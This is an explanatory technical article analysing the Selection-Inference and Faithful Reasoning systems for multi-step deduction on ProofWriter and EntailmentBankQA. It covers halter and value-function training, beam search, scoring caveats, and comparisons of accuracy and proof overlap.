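The training examples come from the gold proofs. Each conclusion in a proof gives one example of the first prompt. The target is "Yes" for the last conclusion and "No" for the others. The last conclusion also gives one example of the second prompt, with the correct option as its target. A three-step proof therefore gives four examples.

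Labels are easy to get this way, but they record where a conclusion stands in the proof, which is not quite the same as whether it answers the question. The gold proof for the runway question starts with a different step from the model's. It first concludes that more runways usually mean less congestion in the area, and its second conclusion only adds that this holds at the airport. A person could answer after the first conclusion, but the labelling rule sets its target to "No".

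The trained halter is similarly cautious about stopping. In one example, the question is whether a rolling ball eventually stops because of electricity, conductivity, friction or magnetism. Given the conclusion that friction will occur between the ball and the surface, the halter output "No". This counts as correct because that conclusion was not the last in the gold proof.

An unnecessary extra round can do harm because the halter reads only the newest conclusion. Another question asks why fanning makes a wood fire burn hotter. The pipeline concluded twice in a row that fanning increases the amount of oxygen exposed to the fire, which is almost the wording of the correct option, but the halter did not stop. The next conclusion was that fanning makes the fire burn more quickly, with no mention of oxygen. The halter stopped there and chose the wrong option, that fanning "provides the energy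 needed to keep the fire going".

The second prompt also has a weakness, because it leaves out the question, which can contain information needed to choose the right answer. In one example, the conclusion was that increasing heat energy causes an ice cube to melt. The right option was that the ice cubes gain energy, but the halter chose "The ice cube's melting point decreases", perhaps because "melting" matched the conclusion's wording most closely.

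### A simpler halter for true-or-false questions

The second prompt would make no sense on ProofWriter, because whether "the lion is nice" more closely matches "True" or "False" depends on the statement in question. Creswell and Shanahan therefore trained a separate halter for this dataset, which decides whether to stop and gives the answer in a single call. Its input is the newest conclusion followed by the question, and its output is "Unknown", "True" or "False". It is trained to output "Unknown" for every intermediate conclusion and the correct answer for the final one.

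This halter is given the question when it answers. Creswell and Shanahan defend the design by noting that every statement in the dataset has a negated twin, so a model that used only the question would be right just half the time. That rules out a halter that ignores the conclusion altogether, but tests of faithfulness are needed to show whether the system as a whole can still take shortcuts.

On the lion problem, the first round gives "The lion is nice". The halter receives:

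*Given the lion is nice. Does it imply that the statement "The lion visits the lion" is True?*

The halter should output "Unknown", and the loop continues. The second round gives "The lion visits the lion". Given this conclusion and the same question, the halter should output "True". For the twin, "The lion does not visit the lion", the right selections and conclusions are the same, but the final output should be "False". Unlike the May rule, this one outputs "False" only when the pipeline has derived something that contradicts the statement.

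The halter also lets the pipeline recover from a wasted round. If the pipeline starts with the useless conclusion that the cow visits the lion, the halter outputs "Unknown", and the two useful steps can follow in rounds two and three. With a fixed count of two rounds, the May system would have marked both the statement and its twin False. That is correct for the twin, but the pipeline would have proved nothing about either.

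### How accurate the halters are

Creswell and Shanahan tested each halter alone by giving it the gold proofs from the test data. The ProofWriter halter gave the right final answer 99.9% of the time at depth 1 and 100% at greater depths, and the EntailmentBankQA halter did so 88.8% of the time.

The first result is less impressive than it looks because the ProofWriter halter has to classify a conclusion as repeating the statement, contradicting it or doing neither, and FaiRR's solver does this with plain string matching. The 88.8% result is more informative because the wording of a conclusion about science rarely matches that of an option. It also means that the halter errs on about one question in nine even when every step of the proof is right.

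Neither test covers all the inputs a halter receives in use. The gold proofs contain only correct and relevant conclusions, whereas the pipeline also produces irrelevant and false ones. The halter doesn't check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. If the inference module wrote "The lion visits the lion" from premises that don't support it, the halter should still answer "True", because it learned to answer from the conclusion it is given.

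### What the system gains by not answering

Returning "Unknown" lets a system avoid guessing. Creswell and Shanahan measured the benefit by scoring only the questions on which the system did not return "Unknown". Accuracy on these questions was nearly perfect at every depth of ProofWriter. On EntailmentBankQA, accuracy was 87.5% when the context contained only relevant sentences (Task 1) and 83.7% when it also contained distractors (Task 2).

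Accuracy on answered questions, often called precision, has to be read together with coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. The two can differ widely, as they do on the five-step ProofWriter problems. SI got 38.4% of these right with the halter but without a search over alternative traces. This is below the 50% expected from random guessing, but "Unknown" answers count as wrong here.

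The table assumes 1,000 such questions, half True and half False, and, for simplicity, that every answer the system gives is right. The system answers 384 questions and leaves 616 open. The table compares this with two other policies. One uses the same proofs but calls every unproved statement False, similar to the May rule. The other calls every statement False without deriving anything.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy on all questions | Precision |
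|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return "Unknown" if there is no proof | 384 | 0 | 616 | 38.4% | 100% |
| Same proofs, but call the rest False | 692 | 308 | 0 | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| Derive nothing, call everything False | 500 | 500 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The first two rows describe the same reasoning. Calling the open questions False adds 308 correct answers and 308 wrong ones, which nearly doubles the accuracy without any extra proofs. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good. Creswell and Shanahan favour the first policy for uses where precision matters most. These rows also show why scores from the May and August papers cannot be compared directly, even for the same dataset and depth.

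### Two meanings of "Unknown"

In the ProofWriter data, Unknown means that the context contains no proof either way. The iterative ProofWriter model has some basis for concluding this because its search is exhaustive. The halter's "Unknown" means only that the pipeline found no answer within the permitted number of rounds. There may be no proof, the proof may be longer than the limit, or the selection module may have missed it.

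A pipeline can miss a proof by repeating the same inference. In a randomly chosen EntailmentBankQA example, the question was whether a tree's trunk mainly provides air, fruit, sunlight or support. The context states that a trunk is a part of a tree for supporting the tree. The pipeline combined this with a sentence about cell walls, then kept concluding that the cell wall protects the plant, until it reached the limit. It output "Unknown", which was better than a guess, but the context contained the answer.

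Creswell and Shanahan removed the statements whose true answer is Unknown, so all the ProofWriter results above concern questions that have an answer. On such questions, returning "Unknown" is always a failure, though a harmless one. The results don't show how the system would treat a statement that has no proof, such as "The cow is nice" in the lion problem. A faultless pipeline would run to the limit and return "Unknown". But each further round is another chance for the inference module to produce "The cow is nice" from premises that don't support it, and one such mistake is enough for the halter to answer "True".

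Creswell and Shanahan came close to testing this when they gave SI and the halter the rules that a problem needed but none of the facts, so that no valid proof was possible. The system returned "Unknown" in 69.7% of cases and gave an answer in the rest. The rate for ordinary unprovable statements could be quite different, because it is unusual for every rule in a context to bear on the question when no fact does. Still, the system did far worse here than on provable statements, where its precision was nearly perfect. Later researchers measured the problem directly with three-way tests that include unprovable statements.

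## Searching over traces with a learned value function

The selection module samples its output, so two runs on the same question can begin with different premises. On the lion problem, one run might start with the useful step from sentences 4, 2 and 1, and another with the useless step from sentences 0 and 3. Each step can be followed by several others, so the possible reasoning traces form a tree, with the original context at the root and a reasoning step on every branch. With five possible selections at every point, the tree would have 3,125 traces of five steps.

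A pipeline without search follows only one path through the tree. Creswell and Shanahan added a beam search, which follows several traces at once and drops the least promising ones after each round. To judge unfinished traces, they fine-tuned another language model, called the value function.

### Training the value function

The training data again come from the gold proofs. The input is the context, the question and the steps so far, followed by the words "The above reasoning steps are". The target is "correct" or "incorrect".

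Every beginning of a gold proof is a "correct" example, so a three-step proof gives three examples, which are the first step, the first two steps, and the whole proof. A program makes an "incorrect" example by taking one of these, replacing a supporting statement with a random one from the context, and having the inference module draw a conclusion from the altered selection. In both of the examples that Creswell and Shanahan print, the altered step is the last one. This method avoids the expense of writing or labeling faulty proofs by hand. The value function's training data also includes premises that don't fit together, which the inference module's training data never does.

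In the lion problem, the first gold step uses sentences 4, 2 and 1. If the program replaces fact 2 with fact 3, that the cow is rough, rule 4 no longer applies. If the inference module wrote "The lion is nice" anyway, as it did with the rule about Erin, the target would be "incorrect" even though the conclusion is true.

Creswell and Shanahan count a step as "correct" only if it is logically valid and lies on the gold path, which they take to be the shortest. A valid detour therefore counts as incorrect. One of their training examples asks which resource causes the most pollution. The last gold step combines two statements, that burning coal is a source of air pollution and that using coal usually requires burning it. The program replaced the statement about pollution with a sentence about coal-fired power stations, and the inference module then concluded that using coal to produce electricity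 usually requires burning coal. This is sensible, but it brings the proof no closer to an answer about pollution, so the target is "incorrect".

A search needs steps that are both valid and useful, so it is convenient to use one label for both. But a low score could then mean that a step is wrong, that it is a detour, or that it belongs to a different, equally good proof. Many ProofWriter questions have several such proofs. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses one score for the steps themselves and another for the trace's prospects.

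The training examples cover this definition unevenly. The useless step from sentences 0 and 3 is "incorrect" by definition, but the program could never produce it from the lion problem, because the program replaces only one premise of a gold step at a time and this step shares no sentence with either gold step. Many of the examples the program does produce are easy to reject. In the other printed example, the random replacement put a rule where a fact belongs, and Creswell and Shanahan say the mistake is very easy to see.

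### How the search works

The score of a trace is the logarithm of the probability that the value function gives to the word "correct":

score = log p("correct" | *C*₀, *q*, *s*₀, *i*₀, …, *s*ₖ, *i*ₖ)

As before, *C*₀ is the original context, *q* the question, and *s* and *i* the selections and inferences so far. A score of 0 would mean certainty, and lower scores are worse. The formula assumes that "correct" and "incorrect" together have nearly all the probability.

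The search has two settings: *P*, the number of candidate steps it samples for each trace, and *B*, the number of traces it keeps. It runs as follows:

1. Starting from an empty trace, run the selection and inference modules *P* times.
2. Score the resulting traces and keep the best *B*.
3. Sample *P* next steps for each of these, which gives *B* × *P* longer traces, and again keep the best *B*.
4. Repeat step 3 until the halter has stopped every trace that remains.

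The table shows the first two rounds on the lion problem with *P* = 3 and *B* = 2. The question is again whether the lion visits the lion, and the probabilities are invented.

| Round | Trace | Selection | New conclusion | p("correct") | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 4, 2, 1 | The lion is nice | 0.90 | −0.11 | yes |
| 1 | Y | 0, 3 | The cow visits the lion | 0.20 | −1.61 | yes |
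| 1 | Z | 5, 2 | The lion visits the lion | 0.05 | −3.00 | no |
| 2 | X1 | 5, "The lion is nice" | The lion visits the lion | 0.95 | −0.05 | yes |
| 2 | X2 | 4, 2, 1 | The lion is nice | 0.30 | −1.20 | no |
| 2 | X3 | 0, 3 | The cow visits the lion | 0.10 | −2.30 | no |
| 2 | Y1 | 4, 2, 1 | The lion is nice | 0.85 | −0.16 | yes |
| 2 | Y2 | 0, 3 | The cow visits the lion | 0.08 | −2.53 | no |
| 2 | Y3 | 5, 2 | The lion visits the lion | 0.04 | −3.22 | no |

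Trace Z applies rule 5 to a fact that doesn't meet the rule's condition. The halter would accept the conclusion, but the value function can reject the trace because it also receives the premises.

After round 2, the halter stops X1 with the answer "True". Y1 is one step behind because its first step was wasted, and can reach the same answer in round 3.

The value function scores the current trace without adding the scores from earlier rounds. Other designs combine scores across steps. In *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) had a model rate each of its own steps and multiplied the ratings together. The equivalent here, adding the logarithms, would give X2 a total of −1.31 and Y1 a total of −1.77. X2, which only repeats a step, would then take Y1's place.

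### What the search costs

Creswell and Shanahan do not give the values of *B* and *P* that they used, so the amount of compute behind their results is unknown. With *P* = 5, *B* = 3 and five rounds, for example, the first round has 5 candidate steps and each later round has 15, for a total of 65. Each candidate needs one call each to the selection module, the inference module and the value function, which makes 195 calls. If the halter checks only the traces that the search keeps, it adds another 15.

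The total is 210 calls, compared with 15 for a pipeline that follows a single trace for five rounds. Exploring the whole tree would take far more computation, since it has 3,905 candidate steps.

Xie and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex model to sample 16 candidates per trace on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 72.0% to 80.2%, while the number of tokens per problem rose from about 300 to 27,700.

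### What the search adds

To measure the effect of the search, Creswell and Shanahan ran SI and Proof Only with and without it. Proof Only is a model that writes the whole proof in one pass, given the question. Both systems used the halter to answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ProofWriter, by depth and overall, and on the two EntailmentBankQA tasks, the second of which includes distractors.

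| System | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | ProofWriter overall | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI + halter | 98.3 | 94.1 | 82.4 | 38.4 | 78.3 | 72.4 | 55.9 |
| SI + halter + search | 99.4 | 98.1 | 92.0 | 63.4 | 88.1 | 83.2 | 72.9 |
| Proof Only + halter | 97.0 | 93.1 | 84.8 | 44.6 | 79.9 | 78.5 | 60.3 |
| Proof Only + halter + search | 98.7 | 96.0 | 90.3 | 56.8 | 85.4 | 82.9 | 76.2 |

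Without search, SI does worse than Proof Only on ProofWriter overall and on both science tasks. It is slightly ahead at depths 1 and 2 but falls behind on longer proofs. So once the models are fine-tuned, splitting each step in two does not by itself make the answers more accurate, and the reason to do it has to be the quality of the proofs.

Search helps both systems, especially on problems with more ways to go wrong. SI gains about 1 point at depth 1 of ProofWriter and 25 points at depth 5. On the science questions, it gains 10.8 points without distractors (Task 1) and 17.0 with them (Task 2). Proof Only gains less than SI almost everywhere, so with search SI is ahead at every ProofWriter depth. The two are nearly tied on Task 1, and Proof Only still leads by 3.3 points on Task 2.

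But with search, Proof Only made up facts on 40% of Task 2 problems, up from 23% without it, while SI still made up none. The value function's training may explain the increase. Its "incorrect" examples contain misplaced statements from the context but no invented ones, so it isn't trained to reject an invented statement that happens to suit the question.

The value function transfers surprisingly well to a new dataset. When Creswell and Shanahan used the one trained on EntailmentBank to guide SI on ProofWriter, accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 88.1% for the one trained on ProofWriter itself. At depth 5, the figures were 61.7% and 63.4%. A model trained on EntailmentBank's sentences about friction and runways can't have learned the quirks of ProofWriter's rules about cows and lions. It probably measures something more general, such as whether the premises are relevant to each other and to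 the question.

Another possible explanation is that much of the gain comes from making several attempts. SI alone fails on 61.6% of the depth-5 questions, mostly by returning "Unknown". If two attempts at a question were independent, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.616² = 62% of the time, which is almost what the full search achieves. Real attempts are not independent, because some questions are harder than others, so it would take more than two. But the ablation has no run that samples several traces without the value function, for instance by taking a vote among the answers, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the 25-point gain comes from the value function.

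### What the scores reward

The supplement to the August paper includes the ten ProofWriter traces with the highest scores. The top trace answers whether the bald eagle sees the rabbit. The gold proof has three steps, and the first is that the rabbit sees the mouse and therefore needs the rabbit. The system's trace has five steps because it takes this first step three times in a row. Its score of −0.0000067 corresponds to a 99.9993% probability that the trace is "correct".

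Three of the ten traces contain a repeated step. Creswell and Shanahan explain that the gold proofs often contain repeats too. For example, their proof that Gary is smart derives the fact that Gary is rough twice, once to show that he is quiet and once to show that he is red. Every beginning of a gold proof counts as "correct", even if it ends in a repeat, so the value function learns that repeating a step is acceptable. A repeat doesn't make the reasoning invalid, but it uses up a round.

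Invalid steps are more serious. Three of the ten traces contain one, and the mistake is the same each time. In one problem, the rule is that if something is green and needs the mouse, the mouse eats the cow. The selection module picked the facts that the dog is green and that the bald eagle needs the mouse. These facts don't show that any one thing meets both conditions, but the inference module drew the rule's conclusion anyway. The conclusion is true because the bald eagle is also green, but proving that takes three more steps. The faulty trace reached the right answer in two steps, while the gold proof has five.

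The random replacements rarely prepare the value function for a near miss like this. If this problem were in the training data and the program replaced the premise that the bald eagle is green, it could choose from 17 other statements in the original context. Eight of them are rules, which would make obvious mistakes, and only one, that the dog is green, would produce the near miss above. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) uses a beam search in which a deterministic checker discards every candidate step that breaks the rules before a learned model ranks the rest. Such a checker would suit ProofWriter's simple English, but EntailmentBank's looser sentences would be much harder to check.

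On the science questions, a trace can also score highly despite an early mistake. One trace began by falsely concluding that doing chores is an inherited characteristic. The later steps did not use this conclusion and correctly showed that pulling a plow is not instinctive behaviour in a horse. The finished trace scored −0.049, or about 95%. If the "incorrect" training examples all have their fault in the last step, as the printed ones do, then a trace with an early mistake and a correct ending resembles neither the correct nor the incorrect examples.

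Four of the five lowest-scoring ProofWriter traces match the gold proof exactly. One of these has only six sentences in its context. In its proof, the tiger is kind, and kind things like the cow, so the tiger likes it. A second rule makes the cow kind when anything likes it. By the first rule again, the cow then likes itself. This proof scored −10.9, a probability of about 1 in 50,000. All four proofs use the same rule in the first and third steps and end with something acting on itself, though it isn't clear why this should lower the score.

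The system still answered all four questions correctly. Beam search only compares traces for the same question, so a trace with a very low score still ranks first if the others score even lower. But a faulty trace among them that scored, say, −9 would rank above the perfect proof.

### Losing the right trace for good

A beam search cannot return to a trace it has dropped. Other searches keep weaker candidates for longer. In *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022) put every pair of statements into a queue, which gives 300 pairs for 25 statements. Their program repeatedly takes the most promising pair, has a model draw a conclusion from it, and adds new pairs containing that conclusion. A pair that looks poor at first stays in the queue and may be tried later.

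A learned model that reads the goal orders the queue, and the search ends after 20 steps, although Creswell and Shanahan describe it as exhaustive. With 25 statements, the program reached 47.4% of the provable goals with the learned order and 5.3% when it took the pairs in order of arrival. The method's main limitation is that every step has exactly two premises. Rule 4 of the lion problem needs two facts besides the rule itself, so applying it would take an intermediate step.

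Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse how a beam search comes to lose the right trace. A PRM, or process reward model, scores individual reasoning steps, much as the value function does. They call an unfinished trace viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer, and they treat each score as the trace's true value plus a bias and a random error. The search loses every viable trace in a round if at least *B* non-viable ones outscore them all. For any cutoff score, the probability of this is at least

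*q* × Pr(Binomial(*n*, *r*) ≥ *B*)

*q* is a lower bound on the probability that all the viable candidates score below the cutoff, *n* is the number of non-viable candidates, and *r* is a lower bound on the probability that a given non-viable candidate scores above it. The second factor is the probability that at least *B* of *n* independent candidates score above the cutoff. With *q* = 0.2, *n* = 5 and *r* = 0.1, the bound is 8.2% for a search that keeps one trace, 1.6% for two and 0.2% for three.

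These risks build up with every round. At 8.2% per round, the search has at least a 35% chance of losing the right trace within five rounds, and at 1.6% it has at least an 8% chance. A wider beam therefore reduces the risk a lot but does not remove it. Sampling more candidates makes a viable step more likely to turn up, but it also makes it more likely that some bad step will score highly by chance. The exact figures depend on errors being independent and normally distributed, which is doubtful for a value function that repeatedly gives near-certain scores to the same kind of mistake.

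On mathematics problems, Joo and Klabjan found that a beam search guided by a PRM did not consistently beat the much simpler method of sampling complete solutions and taking the one with the best score. They had more success with a search that keeps high-scoring traces that differ from one another, so that the whole beam is less likely to share one error. With Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 model and the larger of two search budgets, this search raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 70.2%.

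Even without a learned scorer, a beam search can lose the right answer. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a search that ranks continuations by how often the model samples them. In one constructed case, there are a huge number of possible continuations, and the right one has, for example, a 2% probability at every point. The search can draw as many as 156 samples at each point and still lose the right answer at least half the time, because rare wrong continuations turn up by luck and look more probable than they are. Discarding continuations that turn up too rarely greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

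If the right trace begins in an unpromising way, a search that keeps only one trace can drop it at least three times out of four, however many samples it draws, as He and colleagues prove. This matters for long deductions because the fine-tuned selection module was weakest at choosing their first step. A value function can make up for that weakness only if it recognises good first steps.

*CORE* (2026) proves that its backtracking search never discards a valid solution and finds one whenever one exists. This guarantee requires, among other conditions, that the search has unlimited time and that its checker never rejects the beginning of a valid solution. A learned value function that assigns odds of 1 in 50,000 to a perfect proof could not safely serve as that checker.

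Deduction from a fixed context is more forgiving than these theories suggest, because a trace can recover from a wasted step, as trace Y does in the worked example. In this setting, dropping the gold trace makes the search fail only if the remaining traces run out of rounds before they recover, or if a false conclusion leads the halter to a wrong answer first.

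## Accuracy on generated rule bases

The earliest accuracy figures for SI come from the prompted version of May 2022, which used a 7-billion-parameter model. It averaged 58.75% over ten tasks: bAbI tasks 1, 2, 3, 15 and 16, and ProofWriter problems of depth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5.

For comparison, the team tested the same model without the pipeline, along with a 280-billion-parameter model from the same family. In free answering, a model reads five solved problems and writes the answer to a sixth. In chain of thought, the solved problems also show the reasoning steps. In ranking, the model writes nothing, and a program picks whichever answer option the model finds most probable. The conference version of *Selection-Inference* changed three of the baseline averages, so the table gives both sets of figures (in %):

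| Method | 7B, preprint | 7B, conference | 280B, preprint | 280B, conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 58.75 | 58.75 | not tested | not tested |
| Chain of thought | 41.32 | 41.32 | 44.03 | 44.03 |
| Free answering | 2.94 | 2.94 | 31.19 | 33.84 |
| Ranking | 57.31 | 59.21 | 51.45 | 52.94 |

Both versions describe ten test tasks for SI, although one caption in the conference version mentions 11 datasets. The figures below come from the preprint unless otherwise noted.

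### How the gain depends on the scoring

The abstract of *Selection-Inference* reports that SI improves on the same model's performance by "over 100%", and the introduction reports that SI almost triples it. Neither figure matches the averages, in which SI scored 20 times as high as free answering, 1.4 times as high as chain of thought, and about the same as ranking.

Free answering did so badly largely because of the scoring. The first sentence the model writes has to match the correct answer exactly, apart from capital letters and punctuation. On ProofWriter, the prompt ends with an unfinished sentence, such as *the statement "Erin is not furry" is*, and the model should add "true" or "false". A model that always wrote "true" would get half of these questions right. The 7B model got 0.34% right, so it must nearly always have written something other than "true" or "false" alone, perhaps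 the right word followed by an explanation. Its score is therefore weak evidence about whether it can deduce anything.

SI was scored more leniently. On bAbI, a program took the last word of SI's final conclusion as the answer, so "John is in the garden" counted as "garden". On ProofWriter, the program marked a statement False whenever SI had not derived it, so a pipeline that derives nothing would score 50%.

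Ranking avoids the format problem, but correct guesses raise its score. Random choice would score 50% on ProofWriter, 25% on bAbI tasks 15 and 16, which have four possible answers, and 17% on tasks 1 to 3, which have six. This averages 35% over the ten tasks. A version of SI that derived nothing would average 25%, all from the ProofWriter half. Relative to these baselines, SI gained 34 points and ranking gained 22, so the near tie in the table somewhat understates SI's performance.

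The preprint's claim that ranking with the 7B model is significantly worse than SI (p = 0.012) rests on a difference of 1.4 points. The conference version repeats the claim and p-value, although its new averages contradict them by putting ranking half a point ahead. A cautious reading is that SI gets about as many answers right as ranking does and also supplies a written proof.

SI also beat the 280B model under every method, but that model was weak at this kind of problem. In the team's wider survey, it averaged only 13.6 points above chance on 38 multiple-choice logic tasks. On the ten test tasks, it ranked answers less accurately than the 7B model. The team suggests, but did not test, that the larger model may rely more on prior beliefs, such as the belief that sheep are afraid of wolves, when the context contradicts them.

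The comparison with chain of thought uses the same model but not necessarily the same amount of computation. The conference version argues that the amounts are similar, because a selection and an inference together contain about as many words as one chain-of-thought step. It adds that the model can score existing sentences in parallel, which is faster than writing new ones. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to reread the prompt and context for each call.

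### Which tasks the gain came from

SI's best result was on bAbI task 15, which tests one-step deduction. It was the only method to answer every question correctly. It also significantly outperformed all the others on ProofWriter at depths 0 and 1, but its lead shrank as the proofs got longer. The team attributes this partly to the limits of prompting the selection module.

Prompted SI averaged 57.93% accuracy across the ProofWriter tasks. By the earlier formula for the False-by-default rule, this means the share of true statements SI derived was only 16 percentage points higher than the share of false statements it derived by mistake.

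The 7B model with chain of thought got 15.73% on the same tasks, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it evidently had no such default. Its low score on ProofWriter seems to account for nearly all of SI's overall lead. If every task counts equally, SI's average lead of 17.43 points adds up to 174 points over ten tasks. The ProofWriter lead of 42.2 points per task adds up to 211 over five tasks, or 169 over four if the ProofWriter average leaves out depth 0. Either way, SI had little or no lead on bAbI, where chain of thought may even have been ahead.

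This is hard to reconcile with the human ratings of the bAbI traces, in which raters judged 56% of SI's inferences correct but only 38% of those from chain of thought. Chain of thought can reach a right answer through a wrong step, which would explain part of the discrepancy, and the averages may weight some tasks more than others. The evidence for better reasoning on bAbI comes from the ratings and from task 15, and the overall average adds little.

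### Fine-tuned SI

Fine-tuning both modules on single ProofWriter steps raised accuracy from 57.93% to 78.95%. By the same formula, the gap between the percentages of true and false statements derived grew from 16 to 58 points, so the 21-point rise in accuracy understates the improvement in deduction.

The team compares this score with baselines that were only prompted: 15.73% for the 7B model with chain of thought, and 31.58% for the 280B model answering freely. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the pipeline from that of training. A fairer baseline would be the same 7B model, fine-tuned on the same proofs to write all the steps in one go. The team trained such a model but compared only its steps with SI's, not its final answers. It predicted most of the right steps, but often in the wrong order and with repeated or unnecessary steps. SI's steps matched the gold proofs significantly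 better.

The August system without search scored 78.3% on ProofWriter, almost the same as the 78.95% for fine-tuned SI in May, but only the May score benefited from the False-by-default rule. If fine-tuned SI derived no false statements, its score means that it proved about 58% of the true ones. The model family also changed from Gopher to Chinchilla, so the separate effects of the model and the method are unknown.

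### The Faithful Reasoning system and its rivals

Creswell and Shanahan compared their full system, including the halter and search, with two models that write a complete proof and then an answer in one pass. Proof + Answer is a 7B model trained on gold proofs with the answer at the end. EntailmentWriter + Answer uses Dalvi and colleagues' proof-writing method and adds an answer after the final conclusion. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ProofWriter and on EntailmentBankQA without distractors (Task 1) and with distractors (Task 2).

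| System | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | ProofWriter overall | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful Reasoning system | 99.4 | 98.1 | 92.0 | 63.4 | 88.1 | 83.2 | 72.9 |
| Proof + Answer | 70.9 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 60.4 | 65.4 | 64.6 | 7.8 |
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 50.4 | 55.3 | 52.2 | 56.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 35.0 |

All the ProofWriter questions here have the answer True or False, so random guessing would be right about half the time, and EntailmentWriter + Answer did little better than that. The full system was far ahead at depths 1 to 3, but at depth 5 it led Proof + Answer by only three points.

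That small lead understates the difference. Proof + Answer always answers True or False, and a model that knew the answer to 21% of the questions and guessed the rest would also score about 60%. The full system can return "Unknown" instead, which counts as wrong. If almost all its failures at depth 5 were "Unknown" answers, as its high precision suggests, guessing True or False on those questions would have raised its score from 63.4% to about 82%.

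Much of the full system's advantage on short proofs comes from using the halter to supply the answer. At depth 1, Proof Only, the baseline that writes a proof without an answer, scored 97.0% when the halter supplied the answer. Proof + Answer, which writes similar proofs but has to add its own answer, scored 70.9%. This difference accounts for 26 points of the full system's 28-point lead at that depth. On ProofWriter overall, the halter accounts for 14.5 points of the 22.7-point lead.

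The result is puzzling because the last line of a finished ProofWriter proof either states the sentence in question or contradicts it, so the answer should be easy to read off. Creswell and Shanahan conclude that the one-pass baselines cannot use their own proofs to answer. They argue that poor training isn't the cause, since the baselines predicted the intermediate conclusions well. However, the results of Tafjord and colleagues, discussed below, show that the baselines' low scores aren't representative of one-pass models in general.

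On the science questions, the full system averaged 78.1% over the two tasks. It scored 83.2% on Task 1, where the halter scored 88.8% when given the gold proofs, so more than half of the remaining errors there might persist even with perfect proofs. Proof + Answer scored 7.8% on Task 2, well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. Bad reasoning alone would not normally produce a score that low, so the model probably often failed to produce any of the options.

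### Measuring agreement with the gold proof

Answer accuracy gives no credit for a good proof and no penalty for a bad one. Both SI papers therefore also measure how far a model's steps overlap with those of the gold proof. If *M* is the set of steps the model wrote and *G* the set in the gold proof, the Jaccard similarity is

J = |*M* ∩ *G*| / |*M* ∪ *G*|

This is the number of steps the two proofs share, divided by the number of distinct steps across both. It ranges from 0, when they share no steps, to 1, when they contain the same steps.

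One of the August system's ten highest-scoring ProofWriter traces shows how this works. The question is whether the cat is nice, and the system correctly answered True. One rule in the context says that if something eats the cat and needs the dog, then the cat is cold. The steps in the two proofs are:

| Step | System's trace | Gold proof |
|---|---|---|
| The cat is red and likes the tiger, so it needs the dog. | yes | yes |
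| The tiger needs the bald eagle, so it eats the cat. | yes | yes |
| The tiger eats the cat, so the cat needs the bald eagle. | yes | yes |
| The cat needs the bald eagle, so it eats itself. | no | yes |
| The cat eats itself and needs the dog, so it is cold. | no | yes |
| The tiger eats the cat and the cat needs the dog, so the cat is cold. | yes | no |
| The cat is cold, so it is nice. | yes | yes |

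The proofs share four steps out of seven, so J = 4/7, or 0.57. The step that only the system took is invalid because it uses a different animal to satisfy each of the rule's two conditions.

Creswell and Shanahan also compare the conclusions alone and the selected statements alone, and these measures give the faulty trace higher scores. It shares five of six conclusions with the gold proof, for a score of 0.83. The two proofs also use exactly the same rules and facts from the original context, so a comparison limited to those statements would give a score of 1.

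A valid proof can score lower than this invalid one. Suppose the lion problem also had the rule that anything visiting the cow is nice. The lion visits the cow, so it is nice, and by rule 5 it visits the lion. This proof is valid and as short as the original, but the two share only their last step, so it scores 1/3, or 0.33. Such alternatives are common in ProofWriter.

Because J compares sets, it also ignores order and repetition. A model that wrote "The lion visits the lion" before "The lion is nice" would score 1, even though its first step would depend on a statement it had not yet established. Creswell and Shanahan point out that this may inflate the scores of the one-pass baselines, which can write late steps without working out the early ones. J also fails to penalize a fault in their own system, since a trace that takes the same correct step three times in a row still scores 1.

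Subject to these limits, the results favour SI. On ProofWriter, it had the highest overlap for selected statements and whole steps, while the two one-pass baselines had the highest overlap for conclusions. These baselines often wrote the right conclusion beside the wrong premises, a mismatch that SI's separate inference module should prevent. On the science questions, SI's advantage over them appeared mainly on Task 2, where it had to avoid distractors.

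However, Creswell and Shanahan calculated these scores only for questions that a system did not answer with "Unknown". This leaves out most of SI's failed proofs. Proof + Answer rarely answers "Unknown", so its average includes its worst attempts. At depth 5, SI without search settled only 38.4% of the questions, so its overlap score mostly reflects the problems that were easiest for it.

Sanyal and colleagues use a stricter measure for FaiRR, counting a proof only if it exactly matches a gold proof and the answer is also right. The ProofWriter dataset includes every possible proof, so a valid alternative can pass, but a single wrong step makes the whole proof fail.

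### FaiRR, and what happens when the names change

Sanyal and colleagues trained and tested FaiRR on ProofWriter problems of up to three steps. FaiRR answered 99.2% of the questions correctly, and the iterative ProofWriter model answered 99.8%. Under the strict measure, 98.8% of FaiRR's proofs and 99.7% of the ProofWriter model's proofs were correct.

They then gave both systems the test with unfamiliar names, using five renamed versions of each set of facts and rules. New names make no difference to the logic, so a system that follows the rules should do as well as before. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by depth:

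| Depth | ProofWriter, usual names | FaiRR, usual names | ProofWriter, new names | FaiRR, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof exists | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 79.1 | 96.0 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 76.6 | 93.4 |
| 3 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| All | 99.8 | 99.2 | 89.6 | 96.8 |

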